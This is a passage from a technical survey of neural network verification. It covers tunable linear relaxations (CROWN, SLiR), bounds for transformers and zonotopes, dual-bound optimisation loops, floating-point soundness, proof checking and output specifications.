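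In the example network, CROWN's area rule sets α = 1 for both of the first neurons because u = |l| = 2. This gives y ≥ 2·x1, so the computed lower bound on y − 1 is −3, while the true minimum is −1. The upper line on the last ReLU is then 0.4(y + 2), which gives o ≤ 0.8 − 0.1y. Using α = 1 again to bound y from below gives o ≤ 1.

| Lower slopes | Limits on y − 1 | Bound on o |
|---|---|---|
| α = 1 everywhere | −3 to 2 | 1.0 |
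| α = 1 for the limits, α = 0 for the output | −3 to 2 | 0.8 |
| α = 0 everywhere | −1 to 2 | 0.5 |
| True values | −1 to 1 | 0 |

The linear program with limits −3 and 2 also gives 0.8. Setting α = 0 in the pass that computes the limits raises the lower limit to −1, which shrinks the last ReLU's triangle and lowers the bound to 0.5.

In Xu and colleagues' experiments, the tuned bound was far looser than the linear program's at first but soon became tighter. A new linear program using the tuned limits gave a slightly tighter bound still.

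### A valid line for any slope

ReLU is convenient because the rule "any α from 0 to 1" is so simple. For other functions, a tunable method needs a rule that turns each setting of its parameters into a valid line, and experts have usually derived such rules by hand. Kern, Antal and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting-based Optimizable Linear Relaxations for General Activation Functions*, replace these rules with a single construction called SLiR. Choose any slope m, then move the line mz up until it lies on or above the curve everywhere on [l, u]. The smallest offset that achieves this is

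b(m) = maximum of h(z) − mz over l ≤ z ≤ u.

The line mz + b(m) is a valid upper line by construction for any slope m, and taking the minimum instead of the maximum gives a lower line. A gradient method can therefore change the slopes freely without making the bound unsound.

This is the same one-dimensional problem as the neuron term in the dual bound of Dvijotham and colleagues. That term is the maximum of μz − λh(z), and for λ ≠ 0,

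μz − λh(z) = −λ·(h(z) − (μ/λ)·z).

If λ is negative, the maximum is |λ|·b(m) with m = μ/λ. If λ is positive, it is −λ times the offset of the lower line with slope m. The other terms also match, because during backward substitution an activation has coefficient −λ before the verifier replaces it, and its input has coefficient −μ afterwards. Passing through the weights then gives λ_{k−1} = W_kᵀμ_k for the previous layer, which is the best choice of λ in the dual. The two methods therefore compute the same number when they use the same pre-activation bounds.

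However, the bound is not convex in the slopes, as with Wong and Kolter's α's, so a search over the slopes can get stuck in a local minimum. Neither search can give a tighter bound than the convex-hull limit for given pre-activation bounds.

### The tanh curve on [−2, 2]

The maximum of tanh(z) − mz is either at an end of the interval or at z = ±artanh(√(1 − m)), by the tanh formula from the previous section with m in place of μ/λ.

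The line joining the two ends of the curve has slope m = 0.482. For this slope, the positive candidate is z ≈ 0.907, where tanh(z) ≈ 0.720, so the offset is 0.720 − 0.482 × 0.907 ≈ 0.283. For m = 0.3, the positive candidate is z ≈ 1.210 and the offset is about 0.474. In both cases, the other candidate and the two ends give smaller values.

The main text of the SLiR paper has arctan instead of artanh here, but the appendix gives the correct formula. With arctan, the offset for slope 0.482 would be about 0.253, and the line would cross the curve.

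The table gives the height of four upper lines at three points. The first is the line that CROWN's rule selects.

| Slope | Offset | Height at z = −2 | Height at z = 1 | Height at z = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.582 | 0.199 | −0.964 | 0.781 | 1.362 |
| 0.482 | 0.283 | −0.681 | 0.765 | 1.247 |
| 0.42 | 0.342 | −0.498 | 0.762 | 1.182 |
| 0.3 | 0.474 | −0.126 | 0.774 | 1.074 |
| tanh itself | | −0.964 | 0.762 | 0.964 |

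The line with slope 0.482 is lower than the line with slope 0.3 at the left end and higher at the right end. They cross near z = 1.05. Which of them gives the better bound depends on what the rest of the network does with the neuron:

- If the output is just tanh(z), the bound is the line's height at z = 2. Slope 0.3 gives 1.074 and slope 0.482 gives 1.247.
- If the output is tanh(z) − z, the worst case is at z = −2. Slope 0.482 now gives 1.319 and slope 0.3 gives 1.874.
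- In the small network tanh(x1 + x2) + tanh(x1 − x2), the x2 terms cancel and the bound is twice the height at z = 1. The best slope is about 0.42, which gives the true maximum of 1.523. CROWN's line gives 1.561.

A rule that looks only at l and u therefore can't choose the best slope in every case, even for a single neuron.

### Functions without a closed formula

SLiR can compute the offset exactly whenever it can list the critical points, where the slope of h equals m. Sigmoid works like tanh. For a piecewise linear function, only the endpoints of the pieces need to be checked. The sine function can have many critical points on a long interval, but if m isn't zero, successive peaks of sin(z) − mz steadily rise or fall, so the highest peak in the interval is either the first or the last.

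GELU multiplies its input z by Φ(z), the probability that a standard normal variable is at most z. No closed formula is known for the points where its slope equals a given m. SLiR could search for the maximum numerically with a method that guarantees an upper bound, but would have to repeat the search for every neuron at every gradient step. Instead, it does the slow computation once, before tuning starts.

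First, it approximates the curve by a chain of straight segments, each as long as possible while keeping the error near a tolerance of 0.0001. Ordinary numerical routines choose the segments, so the chain may dip below the curve.

SLiR then raises each segment until it is certain to lie on or above the curve. The raised segments form an upper envelope, and lowering the segments in the same way gives a lower one. Since neighbouring segments may move by different amounts, the envelope can jump where they meet. The jump doesn't make verification unsound, as long as the verifier checks the values on both sides.

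During tuning, SLiR uses the envelope in place of h. A straight segment minus mz reaches its maximum at one of the segment's ends, so computing each new offset takes only a few multiplications and comparisons per segment. One envelope can serve every neuron in a layer, since it covers the widest range that any of them needs.

Straight segments follow a smooth curve much more closely than the pieces that Dvijotham and colleagues use. The previous section's example used 2,000 of those pieces. For tanh on [−2, 2], 125 straight segments of equal width stay within 0.0001 of the curve.

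### Raising the segments safely

To raise a segment with slope γ by a safe amount, SLiR needs an upper bound on h(z) − γz between the segment's ends. It finds this bound with Piyavskii's method, which relies on a Lipschitz constant, a number L (1 for tanh) such that h never changes by more than L per unit of z.

If the method has evaluated a function g with Lipschitz constant L at two points, then between them g can't exceed a line that climbs rightward from the left point at rate L, or one that climbs leftward from the right point at the same rate. The height where the lines cross is therefore an upper limit on g between the two points. The method next evaluates g under the highest crossing, which replaces that crossing with two lower ones, and repeats. SLiR stops when the highest crossing is within 0.0001 of the function, or after 1,000 rounds. The limit is valid either way, so this inner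 search is itself an anytime method.

Kern and colleagues made two improvements. They let the user supply different constants for different parts of the curve, since most activation functions are steep only in places. They also apply the constant to h alone and subtract γz exactly. The standard approach would use L + |γ| as the constant for the difference h(z) − γz. For tanh and γ = 0.482, this gives roofs that climb at 1.482 on both sides, while the improved roof climbs at 0.518 on the left and 1.482 on the right.

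Soundness now depends on the Lipschitz constant. If the user supplies a constant that is too small, the upper bound can fall below the function, and the verifier may report a false property as proved.

### Which slopes are worth trying

Every slope gives a valid line, but some are never useful. If m is steeper than every part of the curve's upper hull, a valid line with a gentler slope lies below it everywhere except possibly at the left end. A similar argument rules out slopes shallower than every part of the hull. For tanh on [−2, 2], the useful upper slopes run from about 0.071, the slope of the curve at z = 2, to 0.582.

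Without this restriction, the tuning was unstable, and the bound got sharply worse after the first gradient step. SLiR therefore tunes an unrestricted number θ and converts it to a slope with a sigmoid:

m = m_min + (m_max − m_min)·s(θ).

The slope stays in the useful range however large a step in θ is. SLiR estimates this range from sampled points. An error in the estimate can loosen the bound but can't make it false, because the offset is still correct for the resulting slope.

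On MNIST networks with the LogLog activation, defined below, the full version of SLiR verified 32 images. A version with a looser range for the slopes verified 25, and one that tuned the slopes directly instead of through θ verified 24.

### How SLiR performed

Kern and colleagues tested SLiR on convolutional networks with six activation functions. For each network, they tried to prove 100 images robust, skipping any that the network misclassified. Each pixel could change by up to 8/255 on MNIST and 1/255 on CIFAR-10. SLiR chose its starting slopes by minimising the area between the two lines, then took 20 gradient steps for each output bound.

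They compared it with α-CROWN and with three methods that construct lines for general functions but don't tune them: LinSyn, SOL and an example-guided method. The table shows how many MNIST images each method verified. The third column counts the images on which an attack failed, which is the most that any sound verifier could prove.

| Activation | Definition | Attack failed | α-CROWN | Best untuned method | SLiR |
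|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AtanSq | arctan(z)² − z | 88 | 3 | 16 | 25 |
| GELU | z·Φ(z) | 92 | 70 | 73 | 75 |
| LiSHT | z·tanh(z) | 95 | 9 | 11 | 86 |
| LogLog | 1 − e^(−e^z) | 85 | numerical failure | 24 | 32 |
| Mish | z·tanh(ln(1 + e^z)) | 92 | 6 | 28 | 66 |
| Swish | z·s(z), with s the sigmoid | 86 | 47 | 76 | 76 |

The paper reports that SLiR verifies up to 7.8 times as many properties as competing methods. This figure comes from LiSHT, where SLiR verified 86 images and the best competitor verified 11. The advantage is much smaller on functions that other methods already handle well. SLiR verified two more images than SOL on GELU and the same number on Swish.

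Most of the gain came from the starting lines. SLiR verified 81 of the LiSHT images before any tuning, and tuning added at most nine images for any of the six functions.

On CIFAR-10, the differences were small. With GELU, SLiR verified 21 of the 60 images on which the attack had failed, and SOL verified 20. With Swish, SOL verified 24 and SLiR verified 23. None of the methods that could handle LiSHT verified any images with it.

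The test networks for functions with exact critical points had six layers of 500 neurons. SLiR and α-CROWN each verified 33 images with sigmoid, while SLiR verified 21 with tanh and α-CROWN verified 20. SLiR also verified 64 images with ELU, which equals z for positive inputs and e^z − 1 otherwise, and which α-CROWN did not support. SLiR was slower than α-CROWN with both sigmoid and tanh, taking 4,966 seconds for the sigmoid images compared with α-CROWN's 3,185.

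SLiR's clearest practical benefit is that it takes less programming. For the activation functions that both tools support, SLiR's rules take 154 lines of code and α-CROWN's take 1,340. Adding a function to SLiR requires only a formula for its critical points or a Lipschitz constant.

### What breaking a function into parts costs

When α-CROWN has no rule for a function, it breaks the function into simpler operations and bounds each one separately. This can make the bounds looser, as it does for LiSHT, defined as z·tanh(z). On [−2, 2], LiSHT is never negative, so a horizontal line at 0 is a valid lower bound. A verifier that uses only the ranges of the two factors, [−2, 2] for z and [−0.964, 0.964] for tanh(z), ignores the fact that they always have the same sign. Any linear lower bound on the product over that box must be about −1.93 or lower when both factors are zero.

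Breaking up a function can also slow verification, because each part adds a step to the backward passes. For the MNIST images with Mish, α-CROWN took 16,172 seconds and SLiR took 6,213. But on the other MNIST networks where both ran, SLiR was 1.4 to 1.9 times slower than α-CROWN.

### Softmax, products and normalisation in transformers

Transformers, the networks behind current language models, contain many operations that combine several changing numbers. An attention layer computes a score for each pair of tokens by multiplying two vectors that both depend on the input. The softmax function turns the scores s_1, …, s_n into positive weights that add up to 1:

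p_i = e^(s_i) / (e^(s_1) + … + e^(s_n)).

The layer then multiplies these weights by further vectors that depend on the input. Layer normalisation subtracts the mean of a group of numbers and divides by their standard deviation. Subtracting the mean is linear, but computing the standard deviation and dividing by it are not.

Bound propagation can handle all of these by breaking them into exponentials, squares, roots, reciprocals and products. *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities* (Shi, Jin and colleagues, 2024) applies this method to vision transformers and to LSTMs, an older type of network for sequences. It also splits hard cases into smaller ones.

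A product needs planes instead of lines. If x lies in [l_x, u_x] and y in [l_y, u_y], then (u_x − x)(y − l_y) can't be negative. Multiplying this out gives a linear upper bound:

xy ≤ u_x·y + l_y·x − u_x·l_y.

The bound is too high by (u_x − x)(y − l_y). When x and y both lie in [−1, 1], the error is 1 at the centre of the box and 4 at the corner x = −1, y = 1. A second plane is exact at that corner and worst at the opposite one, so the better choice again depends on the rest of the network. Halving both ranges divides the largest error by four.

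How the verifier breaks up softmax also matters. Take two scores, each between −1 and 1. The first weight is largest when s_1 = 1 and s_2 = −1, where it is about 0.881. If the verifier uses interval arithmetic and bounds the numerator and denominator separately, it divides the largest numerator, e, by the smallest denominator, 2/e. The result is about 3.69, although a softmax weight can never exceed 1. Dividing through by e^(s_1) first gives

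p_1 = 1/(1 + e^(s_2 − s_1)).

Now s_1 and s_2 appear only as a difference, which is at least −2, and interval arithmetic gives exactly 0.881.

SLiR avoids this kind of loss for functions of one variable, and its rule extends to several. *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) encloses a function of several variables between two piecewise-linear surfaces over a grid. It chooses any slope for each variable and shifts the resulting plane until it clears the surface at every grid point. The paper applies the method to physical systems controlled by a neural network, not to transformers. The method treats the function as a whole, but the grid grows exponentially with the number of variables, so a softmax over hundreds of tokens would be infeasible unless it were split into smaller parts.

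### Zonotopes and language models

Some verifiers for language models work forwards from the input with zonotopes. As *Language Models That Walk the Talk* (2025) defines it, a zonotope is the set of all points

c + β_1·g_1 + … + β_p·g_p, with each β_j between −1 and 1,

where c is a centre and the g's are fixed vectors. A linear layer maps a zonotope exactly to another zonotope. For an activation function, *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses a linear approximation plus an interval for its error. This amounts to enclosing the curve between two parallel lines. On [−2, 2], for instance, tanh(z) equals 0.482z + 0.283β for some β between −1 and 1, and this β becomes a new variable of the zonotope. Two neurons that depend on the same β's keep that connection in later layers, which interval arithmetic would lose.

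*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) applies a zonotope method to GPT-2, a 2019 language model with 124 million parameters and 12 transformer blocks. The aim is to certify that the model's top choice for the next token stays the same under small perturbations. Computing the derivatives of the scores for all 50,257 tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary would be intractable, so the method builds its zonotope for a limited number of them. At a radius of 0.002, it certified 40% of 50 samples.

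These certificates are weaker than the proofs discussed so far because their soundness depends on a safety multiplier. With a multiplier of 1.5, the method certified 54% of the samples. Raising it to 2.0 eliminated unsound results across all 450 combinations of sample and radius tested on GPT-2 and BERT-tiny, a much smaller model. These tests do not guarantee that other certificates are sound.

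## How an anytime bound is run, stopped and checked

Every setting of the dual variables gives a valid bound, but an implementation still needs a starting point, a rule for updating the variables, a way to divide its computing time and a rule for when to stop. Rounding is also a problem, because the proof of validity assumes exact arithmetic.

### The loop

Given a network, an input set S and a violation to bound, a typical program runs as follows:

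1. Compute pre-activation bounds with a cheap method, such as interval arithmetic or CROWN.
2. Choose starting values for the dual variables, evaluate the bound D there, and record it as the best so far.
3. Find a subgradient of D and move the dual variables a short way against it.
4. Evaluate D again. If it is lower than the record, save the new bound and its dual variables.
5. Run the network on the input at which D's input term has its maximum, in case that input breaks the property.
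6. Stop if a stopping test is met, and otherwise return to step 3.

Each evaluation of D also gives a subgradient with almost no extra computation. D is the maximum of L, in which each dual variable multiplies the mismatch in one layer equation. The subgradient for μ_k is therefore the mismatch z_k − W_k a_{k−1} − b_k at the point where L has its maximum. If z_k is larger there than W_k a_{k−1} + b_k, the step lowers μ_k, so large values of z_k add less to L.

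Many programs use Adam for these steps, an optimiser from neural network training that adapts the step size for each variable. Bunel and colleagues used it for the 2018 dual with a step size that fell linearly during the run. Constant step sizes and step sizes proportional to 1/t gave worse results.

### Why a step can make the bound worse

For the small network y = ReLU(x1 + x2) + ReLU(x1 − x2), both neurons can share one dual variable m, and the bound on y is D(m) = 2·max(−2m, 0, 2 + 2m) + 2|m|. The slope of D is 2 between m = −0.5 and m = 0, and −6 below m = −0.5. The table shows a run that starts at m = 0, where D is the interval bound. Step t moves m by 0.2/t times the slope.

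| Step | m | Bound on y | Best so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 1 | −0.4 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| 2 | −0.6 | 3.6 | 3.2 |
| 3 | −0.2 | 3.6 | 3.2 |
| 4 | −0.3 | 3.4 | 3.2 |
| 5 | −0.38 | 3.24 | 3.2 |
| 6 | −0.447 | 3.107 | 3.107 |
| 7 | −0.504 | 3.023 | 3.023 |

The second step overshoots the minimum at −0.5, and the bound rises from 3.2 to 3.6, because the slope gives the direction of the minimum but not its distance. A shorter step would have avoided this. But with many dual variables, even a very short step can raise D, because at a kink the subgradient may describe only one of the linear pieces that meet there.

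A bad step doesn't worsen the reported bound as long as the program keeps its best one. Both 3.2 and 3.6 are valid upper limits on y, so the program can report the lower one. The published pseudocode of Bunel and colleagues instead returns the bound from the last step. With a limit of three steps, it would return 3.6 in this example, even though the first step had already proved y ≤ 3.2.

### When to stop

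There are four natural reasons to stop:

- The best bound on the violation is at or below zero, so the property is proved.
- The network breaks the property on some allowed input, so the property is false.
- The best bound has hardly improved for many steps.
- The time budget is spent.

In the last two cases the answer is "unknown".

For the claim y ≤ 3.2, the program stops after one step, when the bound on the violation reaches exactly zero.

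For the false claim y ≤ 1.8, the bound never reaches zero, but the program can still stop after one step. Once m is negative, the input term has its maximum at x1 = 1. Running the network there gives y = 2 for any allowed x2, which is a counterexample. *Improved Branch and Bound for Neural Network Verification via Lagrangian Decomposition* (De Palma, Bunel and colleagues, 2021), which extends earlier work by Bunel and colleagues, looks for counterexamples in the same way. This method takes little compute but is crude, so it makes sense to run a proper attack before the loop as well.

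For the true claim y ≤ 2.5, the bound on the violation falls from 1.5 towards 0.5, and the program finds no counterexample because none exists. It therefore stops only when progress stalls or time runs out. The stall test needs to allow several steps without improvement, because the best bound in the table doesn't improve between steps 1 and 5 and then starts falling again.

Sometimes a program can show that more time on the current relaxation won't prove the property, by finding a point that the relaxation allows and that violates the property. For the property y ≤ 2.5, the input (1, 0) with both neurons at 1.5 is such a point. The program can then stop and leave the rest of the budget for a tighter relaxation or a split into cases.

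### Dividing the budget

A verifier can spend time optimising the final bound, which reduces the optimisation gap, or tightening the pre-activation bounds, which shrinks the hulls and so reduces the relaxation gap. In the deeper example network of the previous section, a tighter lower limit on one neuron's input reduced the bound from 0.8 to 0.5, which optimising the final bound alone could not have achieved.

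However, there are far more pre-activation bounds than final ones. One of the CIFAR-10 networks that De Palma and colleagues tested has 6,244 hidden neurons. Interval arithmetic is exact for the 4,096 in the first layer, because their inputs are linear functions of the pixels. The other 2,148 each need an upper and a lower bound, which adds 4,296 problems. Running the full loop on each would use up nearly all the time.

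Most programs therefore compute pre-activation bounds with a one-pass method and run the loop only on the final violation. For each layer, De Palma and colleagues take the better of the bounds from CROWN and from Wong and Kolter's method.

Dvijotham and colleagues also run their dual on individual neurons, starting from interval limits, and point out that the user can stop any of these smaller computations early. An unfinished computation gives a limit that is wider than necessary but still correct, and a neuron that the program never reaches keeps its interval limits, so the final bound is valid either way. Narrower limits also preserve earlier progress on the final bound, because with the same dual variables, D becomes a maximum over a smaller set and can only stay the same or fall.

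A few choices reduce the computation this tightening takes. The limits depend on the image and the perturbation but not on the wrong label, so the nine label problems can share one set. Tightening can usually be left until later for neurons whose ReLU is known to be always active or always inactive, since their hulls have no slack. Working from the first layers towards the last also saves computation, because better limits in one layer help to tighten the next.

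### Starting values and batches

The loop can start from CROWN's bound, which is better than starting from zero and takes little computation. As the previous section showed, this bound corresponds to a setting of the dual variables, and a single backward pass computes that setting.

A verifier can reuse results from one problem to start a related one. When a complete verifier splits a problem into cases, De Palma and colleagues start each case from the dual variables of the problem it was split from. They also reduce the initial step size from 0.01 to 0.001, presumably because a large first step would lose the benefit of a good starting point. A verifier can also reuse dual variables when testing the same image at several perturbation sizes.

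Graphics processors can run many loops at once. The loops all multiply vectors by the same weight matrices, so a program can stack the vectors and process them together, as it would a batch of images during training. De Palma and colleagues bounded 200 to 300 cases at a time and computed up to 45,000 pre-activation bounds in one batch.

The cases in a batch may need different amounts of work, and nobody knows in advance how tight each bound has to be. A simple policy is to plot the bound against the number of steps on one problem and set the step limit near where progress slows. De Palma and colleagues start from such a limit and raise it as their branch-and-bound search goes deeper.

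### Lagrangian decomposition

Bunel and colleagues derive their dual, which does not use λ, by Lagrangian decomposition. This technique splits the network into groups of equations. The first group contains the input set and the first layer of weights. Each later group contains one layer of activation functions, replaced by their convex hulls, and the weights that follow it.

The vector z_k then appears in two groups, as the output of one layer of weights and as the input to the next activation functions. Each group gets its own copy, A_k and B_k respectively. The method drops the requirement that the copies be equal and adds ρ_k·(B_k − A_k) to the violation, where ρ_k is a vector of dual variables. The maximum of the result is the bound q(ρ), which is valid for every ρ by the same argument as for D.

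The groups no longer share any variables, so the program can maximise over each one separately. For one neuron, it needs the maximum of ρz − wh over all points (z, h) in the hull, where w is the neuron's component of W_{k+1}ᵀρ_{k+1}. For a ReLU that may be active or inactive, this is the neuron term of the 2018 dual with w in place of λ:

max(ρl, 0, (ρ − w)u).

The 2018 dual optimises a neuron's input and output separately, so the two solutions can contradict each other. Suppose a neuron in an early layer has l = −2, u = 2, μ = −0.5, w = −1 and λ = 0. Maximising −0.5z over the input gives 1, at z = −2. Maximising the output a between 0 and 2 gives 2. The neuron therefore adds 3 to the bound, even though a ReLU that receives −2 outputs 0, not 2. The decomposition optimises the input and output together, so with ρ = −0.5 the neuron adds only max(1, 0, 1) = 1.

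This is why the newer bound is never looser for the same μ on ReLU networks. Evaluating q at the μ that the 2018 solver finds takes little extra computation, and it tightened most of the bounds in Bunel and colleagues' tests, though optimizing q from the start usually worked even better.

Bunel and colleagues gave two ways to run that search. One is the subgradient loop described above, in which the subgradient is the disagreement B_k − A_k. The other, the proximal method, also subtracts a penalty for the squared disagreement. It then improves the z's in small steps. A formula gives the best length for each step, so the user has to choose the strength of the penalty but not a step size. Because the method solves the penalised problem only roughly, the value it reaches could be too low to serve as a bound. The program therefore evaluates q exactly at the final ρ.

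### Speed and tightness against Gurobi

When De Palma and colleagues gave the dual methods equal running time on CIFAR-10 images, the subgradient method on q again gave tighter bounds than the 2018 dual, and the proximal method's bounds were tighter still on average. All three dual methods were tighter than CROWN but took about a thousand times as long. Gurobi, a commercial solver that finds the exact optimum of the hull relaxation, was far slower than any of them. Stopping it early made its bounds much worse and saved little time, because each of its steps takes a long time.

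These tests computed upper bounds on the correct label's lead, but a robustness proof needs a lower bound. So the tests measure how quickly each solver approaches the optimum, not how many images it can certify.

A second experiment used the bounds in a complete verifier on 100 properties per network, with a one-hour limit per property. The table shows the average time, counting each timeout as an hour, and the share of properties that timed out.

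| Method | Base network | Wide network | Deep network |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pass (CROWN or Wong and Kolter) | 2,418 s, 66% | 3,043 s, 84% | 2,055 s, 53% |
| Gurobi | 1,352 s, 25% | 1,237 s, 17% | 783 s, 7% |
| 2018 dual | 813 s, 20% | 639 s, 13% | 257 s, 4% |
| Decomposition, subgradient | 776 s, 19% | 562 s, 12% | 229 s, 3% |
| Decomposition, proximal | 809 s, 20% | 499 s, 10% | 207 s, 3% |

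The dual methods outperformed Gurobi because they were faster, not because their bounds were tighter. On the base network, the subgradient method processed 21 times as many cases as Gurobi in a little over half the time. One-pass bounds were even faster to compute, but too loose to be useful here.

The gap between the two duals is modest. The gap to Gurobi is larger, but it depends partly on hardware, since the dual methods ran on a graphics processor and Gurobi ran on six processor cores. Gurobi timed out far more often in the 2020 experiments, where it used one core, but the 2021 test used a different selection of properties, so the extra cores may not explain the whole change. In both years, the properties came from a benchmark whose designers had left out cases that were easy for every verifier or too hard for all of them.

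Later work also tried to narrow the relaxation gap. *Zonotope Domains for Lagrangian Neural Network Verification* (Jordan, Dimakis and colleagues, 2022) uses zonotopes in the decomposition to preserve some of the dependence between neurons. It reports tighter bounds in less time than both linear programming and earlier Lagrangian methods. The Active Set and Saddle Point solvers apply dual methods to relaxations tighter than the hulls.

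### What an inconclusive bound is good for

A bound that fails to prove the property may still prove a weaker one. If the perturbation radius is not fixed, the program can search for the largest radius it can certify. It keeps one radius that it has certified and one that it has not, tests the radius halfway between them, and repeats.

Suppose the inputs of the small network lie in [−ε, ε] instead of [−1, 1]. The hull bound on y and the true maximum both scale with ε, so they are 3ε and 2ε. The hulls cannot prove y ≤ 2.5 at ε = 1. Bisecting the interval from 0 to 1 gives a proof at 0.5, a proof at 0.75, a failure at 0.875 and a proof at 0.8125. The search converges to about 0.833, although the claim is true up to 1.25. The lower end of the interval is always a certified radius, even if the program stops some of the bound computations early. The upper end is only a radius where the proof failed,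 and the network may well be robust there.

Over a whole test set, bounds give an upper limit on the error rate and attacks give a lower limit, as in the 2018 image experiments. In the GELU test from the previous section, between 75 and 92 images are robust, and 17 are undecided. More time on the bounds can raise the 75, and a better attack can reduce the 92.

Bounds can also help to choose which undecided cases deserve more work. A natural measure is the gap between the bound and the worst violation an attack has found. If the bound is just above zero and the attack came nowhere near success, a tighter relaxation may be enough to verify the case. If the attack almost succeeded, continuing it makes more sense. A high bound alone is weak evidence that an image is vulnerable, because it may only mean that the search stopped early or that the relaxation is loose for that image.

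### Rounding

Floating-point numbers have a fixed number of digits, so computers round most results. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) gives the example of 2^53 + 1 − 2^53 in double precision. Computing it from left to right gives 0, because rounding after the first addition loses the 1, while subtracting before adding gives 1. The result therefore depends on the order of operations, which can differ between the verifier and the machine that runs the network.

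This can invalidate a proof in two ways. The verifier may compute a bound slightly below the true value of D, or the deployed network may behave differently from the exact function the verifier analysed.

The first problem is most serious when a bound barely reaches zero. In the small network, the first step proves y ≤ 3.2 with a margin of zero, so a tiny rounding error could turn a failed proof into a successful one. The sixth step leaves a margin of 0.093, far more than any plausible rounding error in such a small calculation. In a large network, the errors add up over millions of operations, so a safe verifier has to track them or round every result in the direction that loosens the bound.

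These errors can make a verifier unsound in practice. In 2020, *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* presented efficient techniques for finding inputs that showed this for two verifiers.

Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, isolates the second problem by studying a formally verified certifier that computes in exact fractions. It certifies an image if the correct label's lead is larger than the most that any perturbation of size ε could change that lead. This test is loose, but its slack does not always absorb rounding in the network. Murray found images that the certifier had declared robust but that the network, running in single precision, classified differently after a permitted change. These changes had Euclidean lengths between about 0.00000004 and 0.000002.

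At ordinary perturbation sizes, Murray found no false certificates on three normally trained networks, but an attacker who controls the weights can cause them. Murray took an MNIST network, added one million to every neuron in the last hidden layer, and adjusted the output layer to cancel it. In exact arithmetic this leaves the outputs almost unchanged, but in single precision, rounding the large numbers erases small differences between scores. The altered network still classified 98.33% of the test images correctly, and the certifier approved 9,549 of 10,000. For 24 of those, Murray found a permitted perturbation that changed the network's answer. The same alteration produced 204 false certificates on Fashion MNIST and 370 on CIFAR-10, and the search may have missed others.

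Murray bounds how far rounding can move the network's outputs anywhere in the allowed region, then adds that amount to the lead required for a certificate. The check takes milliseconds per image and removes few certificates, except on CIFAR-10. A dual verifier could do the same by requiring a bound at or below −δ instead of zero, where rounding can raise the violation by at most δ.

Accounting for rounding can also reduce the number of certificates a method produces. GPUPoly, a bound propagation method that accounts for rounding, lost most of its certificates on most of Murray's models at single precision. Murray's theory covers only activation functions that computers evaluate without rounding, such as ReLU, so it excludes sigmoid and tanh. Guarantees that account for rounding are therefore harder to combine with wide scope.

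A more direct approach is to verify the program code that runs the network, including its floating-point operations. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) tested general software verifiers on 912 such problems. Without a model of the mathematical library, ESBMC gave 162 correct answers and no wrong ones, and ran out of time or memory on the rest. In the same setting, CBMC gave 371 correct answers and 121 wrong ones.

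### Checking a proof separately

Verifiers are large programs, and rounding is only one source of error. Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer point out in *Generating and Checking DNN Verification Proofs* (NeurIPS 2025) that a verifier normally gives a counterexample when it answers "false" but no evidence when it answers "proved". If the verifier also writes out a proof, a small separate program can check it, and users need to trust only the checker.

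Dual methods are well suited to this because the saved dual variables are already a certificate. For the small network, the checker can evaluate D in exact fractions, which avoids rounding error.

For a deeper network, the checker must also confirm the pre-activation bounds, since a wrong bound invalidates everything that depends on it. The verifier has to either save the dual variables behind each bound or use bounds that the checker can easily recompute. The checker then works from the first layer to the last. It needs floating-point arithmetic with safe rounding when exact fractions are too slow, as they may be for large networks, or when the network uses tanh, most of whose values fractions can't represent exactly.

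In practice, proof checking has developed around complete verifiers. *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022) introduced a way for verifiers that search through cases with linear programming to produce proofs, and checking the proofs was usually much faster than finding them. Marabou, a complete verifier, produces such proofs. For each case, the proof contains multipliers that combine the linear constraints into a contradiction, so the multipliers play much the same role as dual variables.

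Marabou's original checker is part of the verifier. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) describes a version of the checker in Imandra, a language in which developers can write a precise checker and prove it sound.

These proofs can be very large. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) notes that they consume memory and force some verifiers to switch off optimisations. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) describes ways to remove unnecessary parts. Its best algorithm cut average proof size by 37% to 82% and average checking time by 30% to 88%.

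Duong and colleagues save space by storing only a tree of cases as the proof. Each branch fixes one ReLU as active or inactive, and each leaf is a case in which the verifier found no violation. For y ≤ 2.5 in the small network, three leaves are enough: the first neuron inactive, the first active and the second inactive, and both active. The checker confirms that the leaves cover every possibility, then uses a solver to verify that none contains a violation.

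The format isn't tied to one verifier, so Duong and colleagues could add it to two existing tools. Their checker has about 800 lines of code, while leading verifiers have around 20,000. *Generating and Checking DNN Verification Proofs* reports that the checker clearly outperformed earlier proof checking on 400 problems involving 16 networks.

The proof saves space by leaving out the multipliers, so the checker has to solve each leaf again and relies on Gurobi to do so correctly. *Generating and Checking DNN Verification Proofs* acknowledges this and suggests using several solvers as a safeguard. The checker also supports only ReLU networks. A file of dual variables would take more space, but a checker could use it without a solver and for a much wider range of activation functions.

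## Specifications beyond a fixed label

Most of the properties so far have required one label to keep the highest score near a given image, but the dual bound also covers other properties. Dvijotham and colleagues require the output condition to be a finite list of linear inequalities, and the input set S to be bounded and to let the verifier quickly maximise a linear function over it. Properties outside this class require relaxing the condition itself or adding layers to the network.

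### What fits directly

Checking the inequalities one at a time gives the same answer as checking them together, because the property holds exactly when every inequality holds. For example, a controller whose output must stay between two limits needs two checks.

A condition containing "or" is harder. Suppose either "truck" or "automobile" is an acceptable answer for some image. For each wrong label j, at least one of the two acceptable scores must be at least as high as j's. To check this, the verifier can add a layer that outputs M, the larger of the two acceptable scores. The condition becomes "score of j minus M ≤ 0", which is linear in the outputs of the enlarged network, and the dual handles the new layer like max-pooling. Proving that the truck score alone never falls below j's would also be enough, but that is a stronger claim and may be false even when the condition holds.

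Since S appears only in the input term, it doesn't have to be convex or even continuous. For instance, each input could be a 0 or 1 on an edge of a graph, where the edges marked 1 must form a spanning tree (a set of edges that connects all the vertices without cycles). A greedy algorithm finds the tree with the largest total coefficient. Dvijotham and colleagues also list cuts in a graph, but these work only for special kinds of graph, such as planar ones, because maximising a linear function over the cuts of an arbitrary graph is the NP-hard Max-Cut problem.

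### At most k changed pixels

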